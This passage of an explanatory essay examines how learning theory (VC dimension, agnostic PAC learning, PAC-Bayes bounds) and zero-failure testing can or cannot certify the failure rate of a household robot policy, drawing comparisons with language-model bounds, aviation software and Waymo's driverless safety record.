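to the observed failure rate. For a robot, $d$ has to describe the patterns of failed and successful runs that the candidate policies can produce. With 1,000 kitchens and 95% confidence, the formula adds 26 points if $d=10$ and 64 points if $d=100$. If $d=1{,}000$ it adds more than 100 points, so the bound is vacuous.

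When the class contains a perfect rule, the number of examples needed is proportional to $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. Without a perfect rule, the denominator becomes $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the margin $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many examples. No algorithm can improve on these formulas by more than a constant factor. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved this for the case with a perfect rule in 1989, and in 2016 Steve Hanneke found a learner that matches their limit.

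The lower limit comes from a no-free-lunch argument applied within the class. Suppose the class can label $d$ equally likely inputs in every possible way, and the learner sees fewer than half of them. Every labelling of the unseen inputs still fits some rule in the class, so any learner gets half of them wrong on average across those labellings, and its expected error rate is at least a quarter for at least one rule. If the VC dimension is infinite, this argument works for any number of examples. A class therefore has a guarantee that holds for every distribution only if its VC dimension is finite.

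### Why these bounds are vacuous for large networks

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, and modern networks often have more weights than training examples. The random-label experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made it hard to believe that training nevertheless reaches only a small and simple part of the class. The experiment trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on small photographs in ten categories. With the true labels, the network classified all the training images correctly and between 86% and 89% of the test images, depending on the training settings. With random labels, it again classified all the training images correctly, but only 9.8% of the test images, about the same as guessing.

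A VC bound holds for every rule in the class and every distribution, so it must cover the network trained on random labels, whose error rate was 90 points higher on new images than on the training images. The same bound applies to the network trained on true labels, so it must also allow a difference of about 90 points there, although the actual difference was only 11 to 14 points. The bound is correct, but it gives a buyer almost no information about the second network.

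Theorists responded by restricting the class to networks that training tends to produce, for example those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits. Ten times as much training data cut the test error to somewhat over a third of its previous value, but made the bounds almost five times larger. With more data, the weights moved further from their starting values, and the bounds increase with that distance. The effect was strong when the networks learned from one example at a time and weaker with larger batches.

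Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no restriction of this kind can help. In their simplest example, each input consists of a few informative numbers and much more random noise. Training produces a classifier that uses the informative numbers but also fits the noise in its training examples. The fitted noise hardly affects its predictions on new inputs, so its error rate is tiny. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, gives a data set exactly as probable as the original, yet the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A bound that covers all the learned classifiers and nearly all data sets at once can't exclude these reversed sets, so it must allow almost any error rate. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training would produce and that have tiny error rates.

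Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in an experiment with a wide neural network. Their proof concerns *two-sided* bounds, the usual kind, which limit how far the true error can be above or below the observed error. They leave open whether such bounds could work for networks trained with an explicit penalty on large weights.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this is a mystery. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that the VC dimension fails here but argues that other long-established bounds work. One such bound modifies the finite-class bound by replacing $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(1/P(\pi))$, where $P(\pi)$ is a weight the manufacturer gives each policy before seeing the data, and the weights sum to 1. Equal weights give back $\ln|H|$, but the manufacturer can give more weight to policies with short descriptions. A policy that compresses to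 $b$ bits can have weight $2^{-b}$, so a network with millions of parameters adds little to the bound if it compresses to a small file. Wilson cites a related PAC-Bayes bound that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on the ten-category photographs, with at least 95% confidence.

This does not answer the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues that compressibility is itself an assumption about the problem, so it does not explain why networks do well on new inputs. Both positions seem right, but Wilson's point matters more for a guarantee. Badly chosen weights make his bound looser but never false, so a manufacturer can rely on a low bound without knowing why the network compressed so well.

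However, a thousand kitchens are too few for this to help much. For the bound to add at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the manufacturer must describe its policy in about 24 bits, the size of three letters of ordinary text. A policy trained from scratch on those kitchens will almost never fit. But anything the manufacturer fixed before collecting the data doesn't count towards the 24 bits, so if it starts with a network already trained on other material, only the later changes count.

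### Rules that are hard to learn

Marino and Tamburrini gave two-list rules, such as "lift an object if it is empty and on a mat, or if it is plastic and closed", as an example of an unlearnable class. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm learns this class for every distribution. Their proof assumes that the learner must answer with a two-list rule, and that no randomised algorithm can quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe the second assumption, but nobody has proved it.

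The proof turns a sorting puzzle into a learning problem. Someone must put each of several dishes on one of two trays, so that no group on a given list of groups ends up entirely on one tray. This puzzle is *NP-complete*, meaning that a fast method for solving it would solve every problem in NP quickly. Pitt and Valiant construct the examples as follows:

1. Each dish becomes one yes/no feature.
2. For each dish, there is an example labelled "lift" that has every feature except that dish's.
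3. For each listed group, there is an example labelled "leave" that lacks the features of that group and has all the others.

If the puzzle has a solution, a two-list rule fits all the examples. One list requires the features of all dishes not on the first tray, and the other requires the features of all dishes not on the second. Conversely, any two-list rule that fits the examples yields a solution. If $\varepsilon$ is too small to allow a single mistake, an efficient learner would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently.

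The difficulty disappears if the learner can answer in a different form. The rule "(a and b) or (c and d)" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". Every two-list rule can be rewritten this way, as a set of pairs in which at least one condition from each pair must hold. Rules of this form are easy to learn, because the learner can start with every possible pair and delete each one that a "lift" example violates.

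This richer form saves computing time but can require more data. With ten features, there are fewer than 3.5 billion two-list rules, so the bound for a perfect record guarantees an error rate of at most 10%, at 95% confidence, from about 250 examples. The paired form allows up to $2^{210}$ rules, so the same guarantee takes about 1,500 examples.

The learner that deletes pairs also makes mistakes in only one direction. Because it never deletes a pair that the correct rule requires, it may leave a plate on the table but never lifts something it should leave. Pitt and Valiant defined this kind of learning for applications in which one type of error would be catastrophic. The guarantee holds only if the examples are error-free and the correct rule belongs to the class. PAC bounds in general treat a spilled drop and a broken arm as equal errors, as Marino and Tamburrini objected.

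Some classes of rules are hard to learn whatever form the learner's answer takes. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant point out that a class that is hard to learn with one form of answer may still be learnable with another, as the two-list rules are. Servedio credits them with the first hardness results that do not depend on the form of the answer. These results rest on the stronger assumption that certain codes are hard to break, and they show that no efficient learner can predict certain kinds of rules.

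Even these results weaken a guarantee less than Marino and Tamburrini suggested. They limit how quickly a computer can find a good rule in the worst case over all distributions. A manufacturer that already has a policy can apply the finite-class bound to it, however it was produced. If the learning problem was hard and training produced a poor policy, the failures would probably show up in the 1,000 kitchens.

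### Noisy data, imperfect classes and the fixed distribution

The 1984 definition does make the assumptions that Marino and Tamburrini criticised, about error-free examples and a class that contains the correct rule or close approximations to it. But theorists had already removed both assumptions in the early 1990s with *agnostic* PAC learning. In this version, $D$ is a distribution over inputs together with their labels, and the labels may be wrong or partly random. The learner only has to come close to the best rule in its class:

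$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\Big[R(h_S)-\min_{h\in H}R(h)\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The finite-class bound does not require any candidate to be correct. In the example with 1,000 candidates, every observed failure rate is probably within 7.3 percentage points of the true one. If so, and the manufacturer selects the candidate with the lowest observed rate, that candidate's true rate is at most 7.3 points above its observed rate. Its observed rate is no higher than the best candidate's observed rate, which is at most 7.3 points above the best candidate's true rate. The selected policy's true failure rate is therefore at most 14.6 points above that of the best candidate.

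The best policy in the manufacturer's class may still be bad, and no theorem can rule this out in advance. But the manufacturer doesn't have to know beforehand whether the class contains a good policy. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that when observed and true error are close for every policy in the class, a bad choice of class will probably show up in the data. If every candidate fails in 30% of the kitchens, the manufacturer knows that none of them is good enough to sell.

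Without these assumptions, finding the best rule in a class can become computationally hard, even when each rule is a single list of conditions. Mistakes in the labels also change what the bound limits. If the demonstrators sometimes lifted full wine glasses that they should have left, a bound on a cloned policy's errors limits how often the policy departs from the demonstrators' actions, including the mistaken ones. The manufacturer can avoid this by counting broken glasses instead of disagreements with the demonstrators.

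Both versions of PAC learning still assume that the training examples and the later inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The theory allows any distribution, but it has to be the same in training and after deployment. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and may find that knowledge useless in a rainforest. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this requirement a substantial assumption about the "uniformity of nature".

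The union bound accounts for the overfitting that worried Marino and Tamburrini in 2006, provided that the manufacturer counts every policy it could have selected. Their argument still holds in one respect, however, because no calculation on the 1,000 kitchens can establish that customers' kitchens come from the same distribution. If a robot is trained in city kitchens and sold to farmhouses, the formula still gives a margin of 7.3 points, but the failure rate in the farmhouses can be anything up to 100%.

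## Bounds for neural-network policies in new environments

Wilson's weighted bound is tight only for a policy with a large weight, and a network with one exact setting of millions of parameters almost never has one. *PAC-Bayes* theory, which David McAllester and others developed in the late 1990s, eases this problem. The manufacturer selects a range of good policies instead of a single one, and software draws a policy at random from that range for each run.

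### The PAC-Bayes bound

The manufacturer first fixes a *prior* $P$, a probability distribution over policies, without using its 1,000 kitchens. It then uses the kitchens to choose a second distribution, the *posterior* $Q$, which favours policies that did well in them. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the posterior does not have to be calculated with Bayes' rule, and the bound holds even if the prior is a poor guess.

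With $N$ kitchens and confidence $1-\delta$, the following inequality holds for every posterior at once:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

- $\hat R(Q)$ is the observed failure rate, averaged over the $N$ kitchens and over policies drawn from $Q$. $R(Q)$ is the true failure rate of a policy drawn from $Q$ in a new kitchen.
- $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far apart two rates are. It is zero when they are equal.
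- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of $\ln(Q(\pi)/P(\pi))$ over policies $\pi$ drawn from $Q$. It measures how far the data have moved the manufacturer from its prior. The unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.
- $\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)$ is the price of confidence. For 1,000 kitchens and 99% confidence it is 8.75 nats, and 99.9% confidence costs only 2.3 nats more.

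If the posterior keeps only a set of good policies, with the same relative weights they had in the prior, the distance is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a policy drawn from the prior is in the set. If one in 1,000 policies drawn from the prior is in the set, the distance is 6.9 nats, regardless of how many parameters the policies have. If the set contains a single policy, the distance is the same logarithm as in Wilson's bound.

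Suppose that policies drawn from the posterior fail in 5% of the 1,000 kitchens, that the distance is 20 nats, and that the manufacturer wants 99% confidence. The right-hand side is $(20+8.75)/1{,}000\approx 0.029$. The largest true rate within 0.029 of 5%, as measured by kl, is about 12%, which a computer can find by search. The manufacturer can therefore promise a failure rate of at most 12% in new kitchens from the training distribution. A simpler version of the theorem adds $\sqrt{0.029/2}$, or 12 percentage points, to the observed rate and gives a weaker bound of 17%. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) uses the kl form because it is tighter than the alternatives when nothing more is known about the distribution of the data.

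With the same kitchens, observed failures and confidence, the bound depends on the distance as follows:

| Distance from prior to posterior | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 8.4% |
| 20 nats | 12% |
| 200 nats | 31% |
| 2,000 nats | 90% |

The manufacturer must fix the prior before training on the 1,000 kitchens. If it trained a policy on those kitchens and then centred the prior on that policy, it would calculate a distance near zero, and the resulting 8.4% bound could be false.

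The 12% bound also applies to an average over the posterior. If the manufacturer drew one policy for each robot and kept it fixed, the average failure rate across a large fleet would still be at most about 12%, but the bound would allow up to 24% of the robots to fail in half of all kitchens. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed policy may be preferable where safety matters, and they leave converting their random policies into fixed ones to future work.

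### Useful numbers for neural networks

For years the theory gave useful bounds only for very small networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what they believed were the first useful bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. Their networks had millions of parameters and were trained on tens of thousands of images to sort handwritten digits into two classes.

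Dziugaite and Roy began with a network trained in the ordinary way. They replaced each weight with a bell curve centred on its trained value, so that each use of the network drew slightly different weights. They then adjusted the centres and widths of the curves to make the bound as small as possible. Wide curves keep the posterior close to the prior but disturb the network more, so minimising the bound favours weights that tolerate large disturbances. Dziugaite and Roy suspected that ordinary training succeeds only when the weights it finds are surrounded by a large volume of others that work nearly as well.

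The bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, depending on the network's design, compared with 50% for random guessing. This was a surprising theoretical result, but testing on images held back from training gave a much better bound of about 3%.

The same comparison applies to the manufacturer. If it can obtain a second set of 1,000 kitchens and one finished policy fails in 5% of them, the bound on that policy's failure rate is 7.6% at 99% confidence, compared with 12% in the PAC-Bayes example. PAC-Bayes is useful when kitchens are scarce, because the manufacturer can use the same kitchens to choose the policies and to compute the guarantee. Training can also minimise the PAC-Bayes formula directly.

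Later work extended such bounds to larger networks, mostly by compressing the networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Zhou and colleagues with the first useful bound for an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. It also warns that such a bound covers the compressed network and may not hold for the original. To rely on the bound, a robot manufacturer must therefore install the compressed policy.

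The largest models with useful bounds are language models. Early bounds treated each document as one example and worked only for versions of GPT-2 so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) instead treated each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as an example. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the researchers used an inequality for sequences whose steps may depend on earlier ones. This gave bounds better than random guessing for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, whose 70 billion parameters were stored at between 2 and 4 bits each.

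Such a large model can have a useful bound because there is so much text. At 2 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 billion bits, or about 0.12 bits for each of the text's 1.2 trillion tokens. A manufacturer with 1,000 kitchens has far too little data to get a useful bound for a model this large.

The token-level bound also applies only to passages that occurred in the training text. It limits the model's average error when the next token after those passages is redrawn. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this measure is still informative, since many different tokens can follow a given passage, and they found that it closely tracked the performance of GPT-2 models on other tasks. An equivalent bound for a robot would cover its next movement only in situations it had already met, so it would not apply in an unfamiliar kitchen.

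A manufacturer that starts from an existing network needs to count only its changes to that network when computing a bound, and the same holds for language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) computes such bounds for language models trained further by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For very large models, even those changes must be reducible to a small number of parameters.

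### Treating a whole run as one prediction

All these bounds concern programs that give one answer to one input, whereas a robot acts many times and each action affects what it senses next. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, describe the resulting violation of the i.i.d. assumption as a particularly critical issue for robot learning. Majumdar and colleagues avoid the problem within a run by changing what counts as an example:

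1. **An environment plays the part of a data point.** A classifier receives a picture, and the robot receives a kitchen.
2. **A whole run plays the part of a prediction.** A classifier turns the picture into a label. A policy, put to work in the kitchen, produces a record of every state and movement up to the horizon.
3. **The cost of the run plays the part of the classifier's error.** For the table-clearing robot, this is 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other.
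4. **The supervised-learning theorem then applies unchanged.** If the kitchens are i.i.d., so are the costs of any fixed policy in them, and the theorem requires nothing more of the data.

The 100 steps of a run can depend on each other in any way, because the whole run counts as one example. The robot's mechanics and sensors can also be arbitrarily complicated. But separate runs must be independent. If the gripper wears out over the 1,000 kitchens, later runs depend on earlier ones, and the reduction does not correct for that.

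The method also handles random events during a run, such as gusts of wind, if engineers can simulate them and they don't depend on the choice of policy. These events have the same distribution under the prior and the posterior, so they don't add to the distance between the two.

For a small set of candidate policies, Majumdar and colleagues record the cost of every run in a table with one row per environment and one column per policy. They then calculate the policy probabilities that minimise the average cost plus the penalty for distance. This problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. For neural networks, they adjust bell curves over the weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did, but this method is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

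### What the robot certificates cover

Majumdar and colleagues tried the method on a vehicle, a robot arm and a drone. All the guarantees below hold with 99% confidence:

| Robot and candidate policies | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 50 simple controllers | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Vehicle, 50 simple controllers | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
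| Vehicle, 50 simple controllers | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Vehicle, controllers with 10 adjustable numbers | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Arm, neural network | 2,000 objects | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone, 100 simple controllers | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 real flights |

The controllers behind the vehicle's 87.9% guarantee steered by a weighted sum of 20 distance readings, not a neural network. The vehicle moved at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 cylinders. Because there were only 50 candidate controllers, with equal prior weights, the distance between the prior and the learned distribution could not exceed $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats. This is why even 100 environments gave a useful guarantee. When the researchers replaced the 50 candidates with controllers defined by any setting of 10 numbers, the vehicle performed slightly better, but the guarantee from 100 environments fell from 82.2% to 77.6%.

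Only the arm used a neural network. It had to lift an object more than 2 centimetres from a table, using an image from a depth camera. Most of the network came from an existing image classifier, and training adjusted only the last three layers, so the earlier layers did not count towards the distance. The researchers centred the prior on grasps near the object's centre, a sensible first guess. Seeking a guarantee also improved performance in this case. The policy lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects, compared with about 78% for the same network trained without the penalty for distance.

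The arm's task was much simpler than clearing a table. The network computed a position and an angle for the gripper from a single view, and the arm then carried out a fixed grasping motion. Even so, the guarantee allows for failure on almost three in ten objects.

The certificates cover simulated environments drawn from the training distribution, though Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version for distributions that differ from it by a known amount. In the drone example, the courses of cylinders, the flight and the depth sensor are all simulated. The theorem does not guarantee that a real drone flies like the simulated one.

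The 20 hardware flights gave some evidence on that point. The researchers first fitted the simulator's model of the drone's motion to measurements of the real machine. They then flew the drone through real courses it had not seen, and it avoided the obstacles and landed safely in 18 of the 20 flights. This result is compatible with the 88.6% guarantee, though 20 flights are too few to confirm it. The drone had no sensor for obstacles, so motion-capture cameras located everything in the room, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The flights therefore tested the steering and the model of the drone's motion, but not the ability to see obstacles.

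In Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots' performance in unknown territory*, Majumdar said his group's guarantees ranged from about 80% to 95%, depending on the task, and that for a drone in a real environment "95% probably isn't good enough". The same is surely true of a robot that clears tables every day, because at 95% a household could expect it to break something or hit someone about once every three weeks.

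### Priors from simulated environments

A better prior lets the posterior stay closer to it. Describing roughly what the robot will encounter is easier than identifying promising neural-network weights in advance. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) turn such a description into a prior. To teach an arm to grasp mugs, they wrote a program that generates hollow cylinders of different sizes. They produced 50 sets of 50 cylinders and trained a policy on each set. They gave the 50 resulting policies equal probability in the prior, then used 500 digital models of mugs to set the policies' probabilities in the posterior.

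This leaves only 50 candidate networks to choose from, so the distance again cannot exceed 3.9 nats, however large the networks are. The bound is correct even if the cylinders don't closely resemble mugs, but if they are too different, all 50 policies will probably fail on the mugs and the bound will be high.

The guaranteed success rate was 94.6%. An earlier method, which built its prior from human demonstrations, had guaranteed 93% with the same 500 mugs. On a real arm, the policies succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts to lift ten different mugs, without further training. The certificate has the same limits as the drone's because the policies were run on the mugs in the dataset only in simulation, though Agarwal and colleagues call those mugs real-world environments.

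In a second experiment, a simulated drone used an onboard depth camera to fly through a tunnel with 23 obstacles. The researchers compared their method with one that trains the prior on part of the data and computes the bound from the rest. With 980 training environments, their method gave an upper bound of 20.9% on the average cost, compared with 29.8% for the data-splitting method. With 4,480 environments, the bounds were 16.8% and 21.5%. The guarantees were strongest when the generated courses had 30 obstacles, more than the drone would actually face.

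Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 16.8% bound as a guarantee that the drone will get through at least 83.2% of new environments. This seems to be a mistake, because the cost in this experiment was the share of 12 planned manoeuvres that the drone had not completed when it crashed. A drone that crashed on its eleventh manoeuvre in *every* flight would have a cost of 2/12, or 16.7%, and would satisfy the bound. The guarantee therefore limits the average share of manoeuvres left uncompleted, but the share of flights that end in a crash can be much higher. Similarly, if a manufacturer scored its robot by the share of dishes left on the table when the first one broke, a good guarantee could still permit a broken dish at every meal.

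### Withstanding the worst disturbance

A bound on the average over environments also requires disturbances such as wind to follow the same distribution as in training. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer, 2021) removes this requirement for disturbances below a stated strength. Its policy chooses among a few prepared manoeuvres, such as changing to the left lane. For each one, engineers calculate a *funnel*, a region that contains every path the vehicle could take under any disturbance below that strength. During training, a manoeuvre counts as a collision if any part of its funnel touches an obstacle, even if the vehicle itself would have missed it. The loss computed this way is at least as high as the real loss under the worst permitted disturbance, so a PAC-Bayes upper bound on it also applies to the real loss.

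The researchers tested this on a simulated car weaving through traffic on a five-lane highway. As in the tunnel experiment, the cost was the average share of manoeuvres not completed:

| Training method | Bound | Measured without disturbances | Measured with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| With funnels | 16.2% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Without funnels | 16.7% | 15.8% | 17.4% |

Without funnels, the cost under disturbances exceeded the bound. This did not contradict the theorem, because the bound covered only undisturbed driving. With funnels, the bound held, and in this case the car also drove better. For a simulated drone in wind, the bound was 19.7% and the measured cost was 19.0%.

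Gurgen and colleagues discuss a gap in the argument. A disturbance can slightly change what the robot sees, and the policy may then choose a different manoeuvre from the one it chose in training. They reply that good low-level control keeps the robot close to its intended path, so it sees nearly the same thing. The simulations support this reply, but it is not a proof, because a small change in an image can sometimes change a network's choice. The car tests also used random disturbances within the permitted range, which are usually milder than the worst case.

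### Guarantees for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually aims at a high *return*, the total reward over a run, with later rewards counting for less. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, give a lower limit on the expected return. It equals the observed return minus the penalty

$$\sqrt{\frac{R_{\max}^2\,(1-\gamma^{2H})}{T\,(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

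Here $T$ is the number of recorded runs, $H$ the number of steps in each, and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward per step. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how quickly later rewards lose value. The *mixing time* $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps after which the robot's situation no longer depends on where it started. When the mixing time is long, successive steps carry much the same information, so the penalty is larger.

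For example, with 1,000 long runs, a largest reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a distance of 20 nats and 99% confidence, the penalty is about 1.1 if the mixing time is 1 step and 11 if it is 100 steps. The highest possible return is 100. In earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning, the number of runs required grew with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 million for this discount factor. In the new bound, it grows only in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100.

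Zitouni and colleagues recomputed the guarantee during training on four simulated tasks in which jointed bodies, including a four-legged one, learn to move. The guarantee generally became tighter as the policies improved, and the policies performed about as well as those from the standard algorithm the method builds on. The weak point is the mixing time, which nobody knows exactly, so the researchers estimate it from how long the rewards stay correlated. Overestimating it only loosens the guarantee, but underestimating it makes the guarantee stronger than is justified.

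This guarantee covers new runs of the *same* task. If a robot practised in one kitchen, the guarantee would limit how much worse it could perform there later than in the recorded attempts. The manufacturer needs a guarantee for kitchens the robot has never entered, which Majumdar and colleagues' method addresses more directly.

### Certifying a vision-language-action model

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a PAC-Bayes certificate for a vision-language-action model in new environments. The size of these models need not prevent it. A manufacturer could adapt Agarwal and colleagues' method by training 50 versions of an existing model on simulated kitchens and giving them equal weight in the prior. It would then run all 50 in each of its 1,000 kitchens. The distance between the posterior and the prior would be at most 3.9 nats, so if the posterior failed in 5% of the kitchens,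 the manufacturer could promise a failure rate of at most about 9% in new kitchens, with 99% confidence.

The greater difficulty is that 50,000 runs would be needed. Majumdar and colleagues' vehicle simulator took about a hundredth of a second per run, so it could complete them in under ten minutes. If a real robot needed five minutes to clear a table, the runs would take 174 days without a break. Even if every version failed only 5% of the time, about 2,500 runs would end with something broken or someone struck. The manufacturer could do the runs in simulation instead, but the 9% figure would then apply only to simulated kitchens.

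## What testing can show about rare and severe failures

Most of those 50,000 runs would be needed to choose among the 50 versions. A manufacturer that has already chosen one policy can test it alone, in kitchens it did not use for training or selection. The guarantee then depends only on how many runs it makes and how many fail.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the policy's true failure rate is $p$, and the manufacturer tries it once in each of $n$ i.i.d. kitchens. The probability that no run fails is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the manufacturer can rule out, at 95% confidence, every rate that would have produced such a record with a probability below 5%. The highest remaining rate satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

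$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand runs without a failure therefore support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality added a margin of 4.3 percentage points for the same number of kitchens, because it allows for as much chance variation as a failure rate near 50% would produce.

| Failure rate to support | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if exactly one fails |
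|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

When some runs fail, statisticians can use the *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. The drone that landed safely in 18 of 20 real flights had an observed success rate of 90%, but the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the success rate at which 18 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that even 20 successes in 20 trials would give a lower end of only 83.2%.

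Robotics papers often report even fewer trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates each success rate from ten attempts to generate and train a policy, and reports a confidence interval for each. For ten successes in ten attempts, an approximate formula gives an interval from 72% to 100%, while the exact method gives a lower bound of 69%.

### From broken cups to serious injuries

A buyer will accept far fewer serious injuries than broken cups. Suppose the manufacturer wants to support a claim of less than one serious injury per million hours of work. If injuries occur at a constant rate, the same rule applies to hours instead of runs, so the manufacturer needs about three million hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would take 300 days to reach that total. At the target rate, this fleet would still seriously injure someone about every 100 days.

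Those three million hours would come from only 1,000 homes. The limit holds for the average home, but 0.3% of homes could still be ones where the robot injures someone within 300 days. The policy also has to stay the same throughout the test. If engineers retrain it on day 200, the count starts again, because retraining may have introduced a new fault.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did this calculation for aviation standards in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

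Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and then sees it work for $t$ hours without a failure, the observer should give it only a 50% chance of working for another $t$ hours without one. To conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, an observer must have believed nearly that before testing began.

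One way engineers have tried to avoid the long wait is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing less than quadrupled the average time between failures. Common faults appear early, and the remaining ones are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

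Another idea is to install two systems and count on them not to fail together. If two policies each failed in one run in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail in one run in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether failures were independent across 27 separately written versions of one program, using a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two policies trained in the same 1,000 kitchens would probably share weaknesses too.

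Mechanical engineers can also test a part under more stress than it will meet in use. This works because the chance of failure rises predictably with load. Littlewood and Strigini object that software lacks this continuity, since particular combinations of events cause its failures. The same objection seems to apply to neural networks. A robot that copes with a very crowded table may still fail at a nearly empty one with a candle on a mat.

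### What driverless fleets can show

Driverless cars give the best evidence on these limits because they have been in operation far more than any home robot. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that developers would need millions or even billions of test miles. Their best-known figure, which Smith (2018) quotes in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, is 275 million miles. Cars would have to drive that far without a fatal crash to support, at 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than their benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

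By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost Kalra and Paddock's figure, but those miles included at least one fatal crash. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where an oncoming car struck the rider, who died. If this crash counts regardless of fault, and it was the only fatal one, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

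Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to show that it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. The exact confidence interval for three events extends to about nine, or 0.03 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.21. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the fleet has driven for about 11 million hours, enough to support a limit of less than one such crash per million hours. A company can therefore show that it meets the target set for the table-clearing robot, but only after putting a large fleet to work among the public.

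The human benchmark is Waymo's own estimate, adjusted for where its cars drive. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million of Waymo's miles, supports the general result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the study estimated 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. Crashes serious enough that a driver would typically report them to the police were 76% less frequent in Phoenix and 35% less frequent in San Francisco, but 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small. These miles also accumulated over several years, so they cover several software versions rather than one fixed policy.

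### Equal failure rates, unequal harm

Two policies with invented costs show that Marino and Tamburrini were right to worry about disasters behind a small error rate:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
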